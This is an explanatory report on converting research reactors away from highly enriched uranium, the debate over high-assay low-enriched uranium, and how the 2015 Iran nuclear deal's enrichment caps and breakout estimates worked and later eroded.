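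A reactor also counts as converted once its operator loads a single assembly of LEU fuel, even if HEU remains in the core or in storage. The University of Michigan's reactor was counted as converted in 1981, but its used HEU fuel stayed on site until 1987. HEU can also remain after a reactor closes. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but a team from NNSA, Venezuela and the IAEA didn't remove its last HEU until 2026, as Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports. The shipment contained about 13.5 kilograms of uranium.

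The amount of material removed is a better measure of risk. By 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all their HEU, with nearly 7 tons removed, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). The National Academies committee asked the program to publish annual reductions in HEU at reactor sites and to report conversions separately from closures.

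### The largest users are still waiting

The program has mostly converted reactors that use little HEU. The National Academies committee listed 74 civilian research reactors that used HEU or planned to, and found that seven of them used roughly 400 kilograms a year, about 80 percent of the total. Three of the seven are in the United States, three in Europe and one in Russia. The six American and European reactors are all on NNSA's list of reactors waiting for new fuels.

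Fuel consumption is an incomplete measure of risk. Some critical assemblies, which are very low-power reactors for testing core designs, use almost no fuel but store hundreds or even thousands of kilograms of HEU. This HEU is only lightly radioactive, so thieves could handle it more easily than ordinary used fuel.

The program has repeatedly pushed back its deadline. In 2004 it planned to finish by 2013, but by 2014 the target was 2035. The delay was partly due to the fuel failures and partly because the program's list grew from 105 reactors in 2005 to 200 in 2010. The committee considered even 2035 highly uncertain, mainly for political and other nontechnical reasons. It also calculated that the American high-performance reactors would be 65 years old on average by their scheduled conversion. The government might do better to replace reactors that old with new ones designed for LEU.

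As an interim step, the committee recommended that these reactors use existing silicide fuel at the lowest practical enrichment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the committee thought 45 percent or less was probably feasible for all but one of the high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe. At 45 percent, a plate needs only about twice as much uranium as at 93 percent, so silicide is often dense enough. Uranium at 45 percent is still HEU, but it is harder to use in a bomb than weapons-grade uranium.

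In June 2026 US nuclear regulators and NNSA were still discussing how to qualify and manufacture the new fuel. The NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) lists reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on the agenda. For fiscal year 2027 the Department of Energy has requested $118 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply, down from $143 million. The department says the request fell mainly because it received extra money in 2026 for the high-performance reactors, and it will continue to spend that money in 2027. It also plans to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute Norway's remaining HEU.

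### Why operators agreed

Conversion programs generally offered operators a reactor that worked about as well as before at a similar cost. They did not aim to close reactors, although the National Academies committee noted that closure could be an unintended result. The offer was most convincing where a suitable fuel already existed. By 2009 the Department of Energy had converted 17 U.S. university reactors, while the remaining two, at MIT and Missouri, needed denser fuel.

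Operators also got practical help. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* lists help with feasibility studies, the safety analyses that regulators require, and buying the replacement fuel. The United States provided LEU to some countries in exchange for their giving up HEU. This help made conversion attractive to small institutions that couldn't have developed a new fuel themselves.

From 1996 the United States also took back used HEU and LEU fuel that it had supplied to foreign research reactors, as an incentive to convert. Operators who converted could get rid of radioactive waste that would otherwise have been expensive to store and guard. A parallel program returned Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia, and by the end of 2014 the two programs had removed about 3.4 tonnes of HEU.

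American pressure also helped, because many foreign operators depended on the United States for fresh HEU. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project (2023), a research group at the University of Texas that campaigns against civilian HEU, reports that in 2023 US regulators withheld part of the HEU requested for a Belgian reactor because they thought it could convert by 2026. The group also says Germany agreed that year to convert its most powerful research reactor after decades of American pressure. The US government ended HEU exports for medical isotope production, and all the major producers of molybdenum-99, the most widely used isotope for medical scans, have stopped using HEU.

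The Kyoto conversion shows how much effort even a willing operator may need. The project started in the late 2000s and ran into problems with fuel design, transport and licensing (NNSA, 2024). One core could use ordinary silicide fuel, but the other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. South Korea's atomic energy institute made the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed it into hundreds of fuel pieces. The facility paused operations in 2021 and was still waiting for Japan's regulator to let it restart in December 2025, so its researchers lost more than four years of experiments. The conversion did give Kyoto a more flexible facility for testing new fuels.

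The program has done best with operators who needed something from its sponsors. Its incentives worked poorly in Russia, which makes its own HEU and had 32 of the 74 reactors on the committee's list. American and Russian scientists found that most of Russia's domestic research reactors could convert, and completed one conversion in 2014. Plans for four more stalled as relations between the two countries worsened. North Korea refused to discuss conversion.

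The effort to move research reactors off weapons-grade fuel has been more successful with new reactors than with existing ones. As of 2015, the committee knew of no planned reactor in the IAEA's database that would use highly enriched uranium (HEU). The IAEA's governing board approves fuel supplied through the agency for new research reactors, and the committee expected many members, including the United States, to oppose supplying any HEU. Designers who start with low-enriched fuel can plan the core around it, so they don't have to match the performance of an older fuel in a fixed space.

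### A new American exception

The most prominent recent exception is the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, which would test a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2023) reported that it would use weapons-grade HEU, contrary to long-standing US practice for new civilian reactors. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, and the utility Southern Company plan to run it for six months at 200 kilowatts.

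In 2023 Kuperman, von Hippel and other nonproliferation experts asked the government to reconsider. In *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization*, they said the experiment would need more than 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent. That is more than the seven largest users on the National Academies list consumed together in a year. They argued that the damage to national security could exceed the benefit of a speculative technology, and that the experiment could use a safer fuel. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project added that other countries would accuse the United States of hypocrisy, since it had pressed them to give up HEU in new and existing reactors.

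The government went ahead, and in December 2025 the laboratory produced the first of the 72 to 75 batches of fuel salt that the experiment needs, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Idaho National Lab Creates First Batch of Fuel* (2025). The direct risk is small, because theft is less likely at a guarded national laboratory than on a university campus and the United States already has nuclear weapons. The main harm is diplomatic, because the experiment weakens the American argument that civilian research can do without HEU.

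### Is uranium below 20 percent safe enough?

Power companies are also interested in more enriched fuel. Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 percent U-235. Converting research reactors to HALEU reduced proliferation risk, but using it in power reactors might create a new risk.

In *Science*, Kemp and colleagues argue that uranium enriched to about 12 percent or more could be practical for a weapon. When only research reactors used HALEU, a single site rarely held enough to worry about, but many planned power reactors would contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb. Kemp and colleagues propose limiting power reactor fuel to below 10 or 12 percent or, failing that, guarding large quantities of more enriched fuel as strictly as HEU. They also call for a new study by weapons laboratory experts,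 with independent review.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents nuclear scientists and engineers, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It credited IAEA inspections for this record and objected to the United States changing an international threshold on its own. Research reactors use relatively small amounts of HALEU, however, so the record is weaker evidence than it first appears. The society also rejected the article's warning that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's estimate of 3 to 12 months assumes the state must first enrich the uranium further, which is the point in dispute.

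Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubt that such a weapon would be practical. They also argue that Kemp and colleagues quote the former Los Alamos weapons scientist J. Carson Mark selectively. Mark told Congress in 1984 that an explosion was imaginable on paper at enrichments as low as 10 percent, but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous".

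Cosgrove and Read's objection about costs is more persuasive. Kemp and colleagues claim that many reactor designs could accept the lower limit with modest economic consequences, but they cite only a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read point out that fast reactors, which don't slow their neutrons down, need uranium enriched to more than 12 percent. Under the lower limit, developers would have to abandon these reactors or switch them to plutonium, which could make proliferation easier. Some small reactors designed to withstand extreme temperatures would also become unworkable.

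Outsiders can't settle the weapons question about HALEU without classified information. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, wrote that the agency regularly assessed HALEU's risks and was finalizing plans for a National Academies study (NNSA, 2025). Most of the agency's existing reports are classified.

The case for stricter rules rests only partly on the disputed weapon estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed small quantities when it accepted fuel enriched up to 20 percent in 1954, and the new power reactors would need far more. Rules that became stricter with quantity would address this without forbidding designs that need higher enrichment. Lyman (2025) examines one such rule in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, which would set the amount of HALEU that requires the highest level of physical protection. That protection could prevent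 theft but wouldn't keep a government from taking fuel out of its own reactor.

HALEU supplies are growing, partly through the conversion program. In March 2026 NNSA brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility to the United States, where it will become fuel for advanced reactors. This was the largest single international shipment of uranium by NNSA's nuclear material program. The Department of Energy expects the wider program to have made more than 7 tonnes of HALEU available by the end of fiscal year 2027, some of it by diluting surplus HEU.

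## How did the 2015 Iran deal limit enrichment?

Limits on fuel do little to restrain a government that can enrich uranium itself, and by 2015 Iran could do so on a large scale. It had installed about 19,500 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow and held about ten tons of low-enriched uranium. The chapter *3. Uranium* in *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts Iran's breakout time (how long it would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium) at two to three months.

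The 2015 agreement, the JCPOA, let Iran keep enriching uranium but aimed to extend its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to at least a year. According to the Arms Control Association, the six powers could not make breakout impossible, so their realistic goal was to make it harder and less attractive.

### The caps

At Natanz, Iran could enrich with at most 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest and weakest type, the IR-1. Annex I, in the EEAS text, adds that they must stay in no more than 30 cascades "in their current configurations". Lewis, in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*, reports that each cascade held either 164 or 174 machines. (Sixteen of the smaller size and fourteen of the larger make exactly 5,060.)

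The deal's wording on configurations fixed how the centrifuges were piped together as well as how many there were. If Iran had rebuilt the cascades with more stages, it would have broken the agreement before it enriched any uranium past the limit.

The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent U-235, a level suited to power reactor fuel. Iran could also keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. In his US Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that the permitted centrifuges would produce about 100 kilograms of this gas a month, so Iran would reach the cap in about three months. It would then have to dilute the surplus back to natural uranium, sell it abroad or stop the centrifuges.

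Finished reactor fuel could be exempt from the stockpile cap, but for fuel made in Iran, a technical group first had to agree that it couldn't readily be turned back into gas. Annex I suggests adding impurities to the fuel as one way to meet this condition, which is a modest version of the 1946 denaturing idea. Iran's research reactor in Tehran needed uranium enriched to almost 20 percent. If Iran couldn't buy that fuel commercially, the other parties would supply the uranium about 5 kilograms at a time. Iran would get each new lot only after inspectors confirmed that it had made the previous one into fuel or irradiation targets.

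Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz. It could have no nuclear material at Fordow, which it had built inside a mountain. This simplified inspections, because any uranium there beyond the residue of past operations would be a violation, whatever its enrichment.

With better centrifuges, Iran could have enriched more uranium without exceeding the limit on machine numbers. In theory, one IR-8, Iran's most advanced type, might do the work of more than ten IR-1s. For ten years, the deal therefore allowed Iran to test advanced types only as single machines or in small groups, such as ten IR-4s. Iran needed approval from the parties' joint commission to build a prototype of a new type. The deal also barred Iran from making more IR-1s while it had more than 500 spares. From the end of year 8, Iran could make IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, but for two years it had to make them without the rotor, the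 part that spins.

The limits had different lifetimes, counted from January 2016:

| Measure | Duration |
|---|---|
| No complete IR-6 or IR-8 centrifuges beyond those for testing | 10 years (parts without rotors allowed after year 8) |
| At most 5,060 IR-1s enriching at Natanz | 10 years |
| Small-scale tests only for advanced centrifuges | 10 years (groups of up to 30 IR-6s or IR-8s after 8.5 years) |
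| Enrichment up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stockpile up to 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz only | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, the key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

None of the main limits ran its full term, because Iran began exceeding them in 2019.

The enrichment plant the deal permitted was too small to be of much civilian use. *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015) estimates that fueling Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. If each centrifuge did about one SWU a year, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would need almost 20 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, but only about a year to make enough uranium for a bomb. No cap on centrifuges could have both let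 Iran fuel Bushehr itself and kept it a year from a bomb. The cap didn't reduce Iran's electricity output, because Russia had a contract to supply all of Bushehr's fuel for ten years.

### Changes to the equipment

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the physical changes the agreement required before sanctions relief. Some would have been much harder to undo than others.

The largest change was that Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored them in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It also removed and stored their pipework, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters that control motor speed. Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a broken one of the same type, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It had an extra year to finish this work at Fordow, and *Statement by IAEA Director General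 Yukiya Amano on Iran* confirmed in January 2017 that Iran had met the deadline.

Storing the centrifuges kept Iran from expanding enrichment quickly or secretly, but Iran still owned them. Albright pointed out that much of the equipment for feeding gas into the cascades and drawing it off would also stay in place at Natanz. This would give Iran a head start if it ever reinstalled the centrifuges.

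Some critics wanted the spare centrifuges destroyed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written by a former US official, calls this the worst possible choice. Centrifuges break down, so without spares Iran would have demanded factories to make replacements. Intelligence agencies would then have had to distinguish signs of a secret program from legal centrifuge production. Keeping the spares in storage made hidden production easier to notice, although it also made breakout at Natanz easier.

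At Fordow, Iran kept 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in six cascades. It disconnected two cascades from the uranium feed so that they could separate isotopes of other elements for medicine or industry. It removed the "pipework that enables crossover tandem connections" from the other four. This pipework let two cascades work as one system, and before 2013 Iran had used two such linked pairs to make uranium enriched to almost 20 percent. Iran could have refitted the pipes, and Annex I specifies nothing that would have made this especially slow. The main protection was that inspectors could visit every day.

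The research cascades at Natanz needed a different limit, because Iran couldn't test a centrifuge properly without enriching some uranium. The deal required Iran to weld the outlet pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. Iran could measure how well the machines separated the gas, but it could collect only natural uranium. To keep any enriched uranium, it would have had to cut into the pipework at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Iran could still learn how to build better centrifuges, and no later agreement could undo that learning.

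Iran also disabled one pilot cascade of IR-1s at Natanz. It removed the rotors and the control and electrical systems, and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. To run that cascade again, Iran would have needed new pipework as well as rotors. This was the hardest enrichment measure to reverse, but it applied to a single cascade of Iran's weakest machines. Iran put about a thousand IR-2m centrifuges, each several times as productive as an IR-1, into storage without disabling them in this way.

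### How to calculate separative work

An enrichment plant divides its feed into an enriched product and depleted leftovers, called tails. The work depends on how much of each there is and how enriched each is. Energy Education's *Separative work unit* gives the standard formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their fractions of U-235. V is the "value function":

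V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure U-235 or pure U-238. The formula therefore measures how much the plant has separated the isotopes. The result is in kilograms, but it isn't the weight of any material. According to an MIT course note, the cost of an enrichment job is proportional to this result.

The amount of feed follows from the fact that no U-235 disappears along the way:

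F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

The tails are whatever is left, so T = F − P.

A plant making 1 kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent U-235), with 0.3 percent left in the tails, needs about 218 kilograms of feed and produces about 217 kilograms of tails. The three terms of the formula come to 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

Starting with partly enriched uranium saves a great deal of enrichment work. The table shows what it takes to make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from different starting materials. For the three enriched materials, the plant stops extracting uranium-235 from the tails, the leftover uranium, once they fall to the natural level of 0.711 percent, because it can use them as ordinary feed.

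| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0 |
| 3.67 percent | 30 kg | 52 SWU | 73 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 16 SWU | 92 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4 SWU | 98 percent |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes almost three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The later stages take less work because there is less material to enrich. When the uranium reaches 20 percent, less than 5 of the original 218 kilograms remain. (Holdren's figure for 5 percent fuel is slightly lower, at 71 percent, because it assumes that the second step extracts more U-235 from the leftovers.)

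A cap of 3.67 percent therefore provides little protection if the state can accumulate as much uranium at that level as it likes.

### Why the answer was about a year

A significant quantity contains 25 kilograms of U-235, which is the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes 193 SWU per kilogram, or about 5,360 SWU in total. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges did 1 SWU a year, Iran would need about 12.7 months.

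The permitted stockpile would have shortened this a little. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and the rest is fluorine. Enriching that uranium from 3.67 to 90 percent would take about 350 SWU and yield about 6.7 kilograms, roughly a quarter of what Iran would need. The other 21 kilograms would have to come from natural uranium and would take about 4,060 SWU. The total of roughly 4,400 SWU would take about 10.5 months at 1 SWU per machine per year, or 11.6 months at 0.9.

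A real attempt would probably take longer than this ideal estimate, because Iran hadn't designed the cascades for high enrichment and had never made weapons-grade uranium. Albright modeled about 6,000 IR-1s in more detail and got an average of 12 to 14 months, with a minimum of 11 to 12. The US government's official figure was at least a year. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the technical analysis behind the deal came from scientists at the national laboratories and elsewhere in the department.

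The cap on the stockpile mattered as much as the cap on centrifuges. If Iran had kept to 5,060 centrifuges but accumulated about 1,240 kilograms of the 3.67 percent gas, it could have made enough enriched uranium for a bomb entirely from that stock. This would have cut the work to about 1,460 SWU and the time to three and a half months. With only 300 kilograms in stock, Iran would have needed about 15,300 centrifuges to break out that fast, which is about three times the cap and almost as many IR-1s as it had installed at Natanz before the deal.

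Uranium enriched to 20 percent would have made breakout even easier. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1s to break out in four weeks with the stockpile held at 300 kilograms. But the permitted 5,060 could have done it in about a month if Iran had fed them some 190 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent. Iran had 196 kilograms of this material in November 2013, before an interim agreement made it dilute or convert the material.

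The breakout time would have shortened before the deal expired. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes a confidential plan that let Iran install 2,500 to 3,500 better centrifuges in years 11 to 13. The institute calculated that capacity would roughly triple to about 14,600 SWU a year and that breakout time would fall to four months. The Arms Control Association had written that capacity would stay the same in those years. The caps on the stockpile and enrichment level would have remained until year 15. After that, Albright, who heads the institute, expected breakout time to fall to a few days as Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment and installed thousands of advanced centrifuges, as it planned to do.

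### How much work could an IR-1 do?

The one-year breakout estimate depends on how much each centrifuge produces, and Iran's record was open to interpretation. US officials assumed 0.9 to 1 SWU a year per centrifuge, while Iran used 0.66. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, and Simon Henderson questioned both figures in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. They noted that broken or disconnected machines could have lowered the average, so a plant in good repair might do better. In 2014 a senior Iranian official, Ali Akbar Salehi, gave a practical output that they converted to as much as 1.3 SWU, which would cut the breakout time to seven or eight months.

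The former official writing for Brookings thought it unlikely that Iran had been hiding much capacity. Iran had wanted to build up its stock of enriched uranium for eight years, so it had every reason to run its centrifuges as well as it could. The US government also had some independent evidence. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) cites a New York Times report that the government tested its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s.

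Some estimates reached a one-year breakout time from different assumptions. Lincy and Milhollin assumed that each machine produced only 0.79 SWU, but also that a bomb needed only 16 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in its finished core, well below the IAEA's planning figure. Combining their smaller bomb with the US government's figure of 1 SWU per machine gives about nine and a half months.

Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year instead of limiting the number of machines. The final agreement partly adopted this approach by requiring an agreed procedure for measuring centrifuge performance. The plan for years 11 to 13 also lowered the number of machines allowed as the output of each rose, from 3,500 at 3.6 SWU to 2,500 at 5 SWU. But the limit stayed at 2,500 for machines above 5 SWU, so with 6 SWU from each machine, Iran could have had 15,000 SWU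 of capacity instead of the intended 12,500 or so.

### Could Iran have reinstalled the spare machines?

The official estimate of Iran's breakout time assumed that the stored centrifuges would stay in storage, which Alan Kuperman found absurd. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published shortly before the final deal, he put the true breakout time at about three months. He calculated that building a bomb with half as much uranium would cut the time to six months, using some of Iran's near-20 percent enriched uranium would cut it to four, and reinstalling IR-2m centrifuges would cut it by another month.

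Graham Allison and Gary Samore had already answered much of this in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They expected that reassembling and repairing the centrifuges would take weeks or months, and that inspectors would notice as soon as Iran took them out of storage. Kuperman replied that a state breaking out openly would expect to be noticed. Both points are right. Monitoring would alert other governments when the breakout began, but the time they had to respond would depend on how fast Iran installed the centrifuges.

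The final text settled one of the disagreements by requiring Iran to make its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent into fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad, and the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done so. Without that material, Kuperman's method gives a breakout time of about five months. Much of the remaining gap comes from his assumption that Iran would build a smaller bomb, which the Brookings author thought a country building its first weapon would be unlikely to risk.

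Estimates of how fast Iran could reinstall the machines varied widely. Moniz told the Senate it would take two to three years. Salehi warned that Iran could do it in 45 days, which a Belfer Center policy brief considered plausible. Iran had installed about 6,000 centrifuges in its fastest year, so restoring some 13,000 in 45 days would have required about 18 times that pace. Iran would already have had the finished machines, but it would still have had to install, balance and spin them up without breaking them.

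Albright's estimate is more informative because it doesn't depend on an unusually fast pace. He assumed that Iran would reinstall two cascades a month, close to the low end of the rate implied by Moniz's figure, but would start with the IR-2m machines. A thousand of these, at 4 SWU a year each, would add 4,000 SWU a year and almost double the plant's capacity within three months. He calculated that breakout would then take six to seven months, compared with nine to ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s. Adding up the output month by month from the figures above also gives about six and a half months.

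This seems to be the most serious objection to the official figure. It matters little that reinstalling all the equipment would take two to three years if the most useful tenth could be running in three months. Albright recommended making the IR-2m centrifuges harder, or even impossible, to redeploy.

### Breakout somewhere else

All of these estimates cover declared plants only. The IAEA could count the rotor tubes and bellows that Iran declared, but Albright noted that the agreement gave inspectors no sure way to find out how many Iran had made in total. Some experts thought Iran might have up to 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, though it had installed only about a thousand. Albright wanted inspectors to demand records of imported materials, such as high-strength steel and carbon fiber, so they could estimate how many parts Iran had made.

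Inspectors could also ask to visit suspicious sites, but Iran could delay access for up to 24 days. Albright judged that this was too short to hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges, but might be long enough to remove a specially designed plant with tens or at most a few hundred advanced machines. Once inspectors had evidence, governments would need time to agree on what it meant. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months, using up much of the year's warning.

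The limits on material would also have slowed a hidden plant somewhat. Suppose Iran had 300 secret centrifuges, each doing 4 SWU a year, for a total of 1,200. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from natural uranium would take about four and a half years. Diverting the entire permitted stockpile to the plant would cut that only to about three years and eight months, and inspectors would probably notice. With enough uranium already enriched to 20 percent, the same plant could finish in a little over four months.

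## How did the Iran limits hold up?

Iran kept to the deal's enrichment limits for almost three and a half years, including more than a year after the United States left the deal. It then abandoned them step by step, and by June 2025 it had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs. Iran never rushed to build a bomb while the limits were in force, so nobody found out whether the one-year breakout estimate was right.

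### Compliance, then a slow exit

The IAEA began verifying the limits on 16 January 2016. Iran slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water twice that year and sent the surplus abroad. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions over the following months. A year later, the IAEA (2019) reported that Iran had still not enriched uranium above 3.67 percent.

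On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani said that Iran would no longer observe the stockpile cap, and that it would exceed the enrichment cap in 60 days unless the remaining parties to the deal delivered the promised sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* therefore describes the first breaches as long expected.

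The first breaches were also small. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA measured 205.0 kilograms of low-enriched uranium against a limit of 202.8 kilograms (the uranium in 300 kilograms of gas). A week later Iran was enriching above the 3.67 percent limit, initially to about 4.5 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the two breaches together shortened breakout time by about half a month. Starting this way made much more sense for a government trying to bargain than for one rushing to build a bomb.

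Iran then installed advanced centrifuges, resumed enrichment at Fordow and, in January 2020, renounced any limit on the number of centrifuges. The largest steps followed attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. After a leading Iranian nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered a return to 20 percent enrichment, which began in January 2021. Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether on 23 February, and it started enriching to 60 percent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz.

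The IAEA's figures for June 2025 show how far Iran eventually went:

| | Limit under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for enriching uranium | 5,060 | More than 20,000 installed |
| Full-sized cascades for enriching uranium | 30 | 125 installed |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67 percent | 60 percent |
| Total enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | None | 440.9 kg |

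Breakout time shrank accordingly. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb, down from about 12 months in 2018.

The time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb kept falling as its stock of 60 percent uranium grew. Enriching about 42 kilograms of that stock to 90 percent yields one significant quantity and takes only about 114 separative work units (SWU). If each of the roughly 1,220 IR-6 centrifuges running at Fordow in May 2025 did 5 SWU a year, they could have finished in about a week. This estimate ignores any time Iran would have spent adjusting the cascades. But an operator with material to spare can save time by leaving more U-235 in the tails, and the Institute for Science and International Security put the minimum at two to three days.

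None of these figures includes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. US intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one.

### The new pipework at Fordow

The clearest test of whether inspectors would notice a change to a cascade came in January 2023 at Fordow, Iran's underground plant. By then Iran said it was no longer bound by the 2015 limits on cascade layout, but its older safeguards agreement with the IAEA still required it to declare changes to a plant's design or operation before making them.

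Iran had two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each at Fordow. One had modified sub-headers, part of its internal pipework, which made its configuration easier to change. Iran told the IAEA in November 2022 that the two cascades could now operate as a linked pair, and on 22 November inspectors confirmed that the pair was enriching uranium from 5 to 60 percent. Three days later the agency told Iran that it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

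According to the IAEA's report of 1 February 2023, Iran changed the connections between the two cascades on 16 January, after inspectors had finished an unannounced visit that day. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The cascades were still enriching uranium from 5 to 60 percent, but the connections between them were "substantially different" from those Iran had declared.

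The IAEA wrote to Iran on 23 January that Iran should have declared the change in advance. Two days later Iran supplied updated design information, and inspectors examined the plant again. Iran replied publicly that it had already declared its operating modes, and its atomic energy organization said an inspector had made a mistake. The IAEA stood by its account.

Samples that inspectors took at Fordow on 22 January contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which made the episode more alarming. Iran attributed these to unintended fluctuations, and the agency found no sign that Iran had collected uranium at that level.

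Inspection worked here, uncovering an undeclared change within five days, but that was a large part of the 12 days that Kahl said a month later Iran would need for breakout. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could have asked to visit Fordow every day and might have found the new connections on 17 January, but Iran had ended that right in February 2021. The deal's continuous enrichment monitors might not have helped, because the level of the declared product hadn't changed, and Iran had them removed in June 2022 anyway.

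Iran could also produce much more 60 percent uranium without adding any machines. On 5 December 2024 it began feeding the linked IR-6 cascades with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. According to the IAEA, this raised Fordow's output to more than 34 kilograms a month, enough for a bomb about every five weeks once enriched further. Fordow and Natanz together had previously made about 5 to 7 kilograms a month. A limit on the stock of 20 percent uranium would have prevented this increase, but a limit on machines or pipes alone would not have.

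### Better machines under the same cap

Iranian officials have said the IR-6 enriches uranium ten times as fast as the IR-1. The Institute for Science and International Security has used figures of roughly 5 to 7 SWU a year, about five to eight times the US estimate for an IR-1.

The IAEA's production figures allow a rough check. Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, up to 350 IR-6s at Fordow turned about 560 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent into about 167 kilograms at 60 percent. By the standard formula for separative work, that is about 6 SWU per machine per year. Another 870 IR-6s, which started from natural uranium, achieved perhaps 4 to 5 SWU each per year, depending on how much U-235 they left in the tails. In practice, an IR-6 seems to have done the work of about four to six IR-1s, well short of the Iranian claim.

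That is still enough to undermine a cap on the number of machines. If 5,060 IR-6s at 5 SWU each replaced the IR-1s, breakout from natural uranium would take about two and a half months instead of about a year.

The next table estimates the capacity of the full-sized cascades installed at Fordow and the main Natanz plant in May 2025. It assumes about 170 to 175 machines per cascade and uses Albright's figure of 4 SWU for the IR-2m. It applies the same figure to the IR-4, a similar machine.

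| Type | Cascades | Machines | SWU per machine per year | Total SWU per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 42 | About 7,100 | 0.9 | About 6,400 |
| IR-2m | 39 | About 6,800 | 4 | About 27,000 |
| IR-4 | 23 | About 4,000 | 4 | About 16,000 |
| IR-6 | 13 | About 2,300 | 5 | About 11,500 |
| Total | 117 | About 20,200 | | About 61,000 |

Iran was running only about three-quarters of this capacity. Still, the installed total shows that the number of machines is a poor measure of enrichment capacity. Iran had installed about four times as many centrifuges as the deal allowed, but they had about twelve times the permitted capacity. IR-1s made up a third of the machines and provided a tenth of the capacity. At the main Natanz plant, Iran had 36 cascades of IR-1s, only six more than the deal had permitted, so almost all the growth there came from better centrifuge types.

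The deal's restriction of advanced centrifuges to small-scale tests was therefore as important as its cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, and it depended more on Iran's continued consent.

### What Iran could restore, and what inspectors could not

Before the deal, Albright worried most about the roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges that Iran would store intact. By May 2025 Iran had installed about 6,800 IR-2ms. The stored machines could account for only about 1,000 of these, so nearly 6,000 must have come from new production or from stocks that inspectors had never counted.

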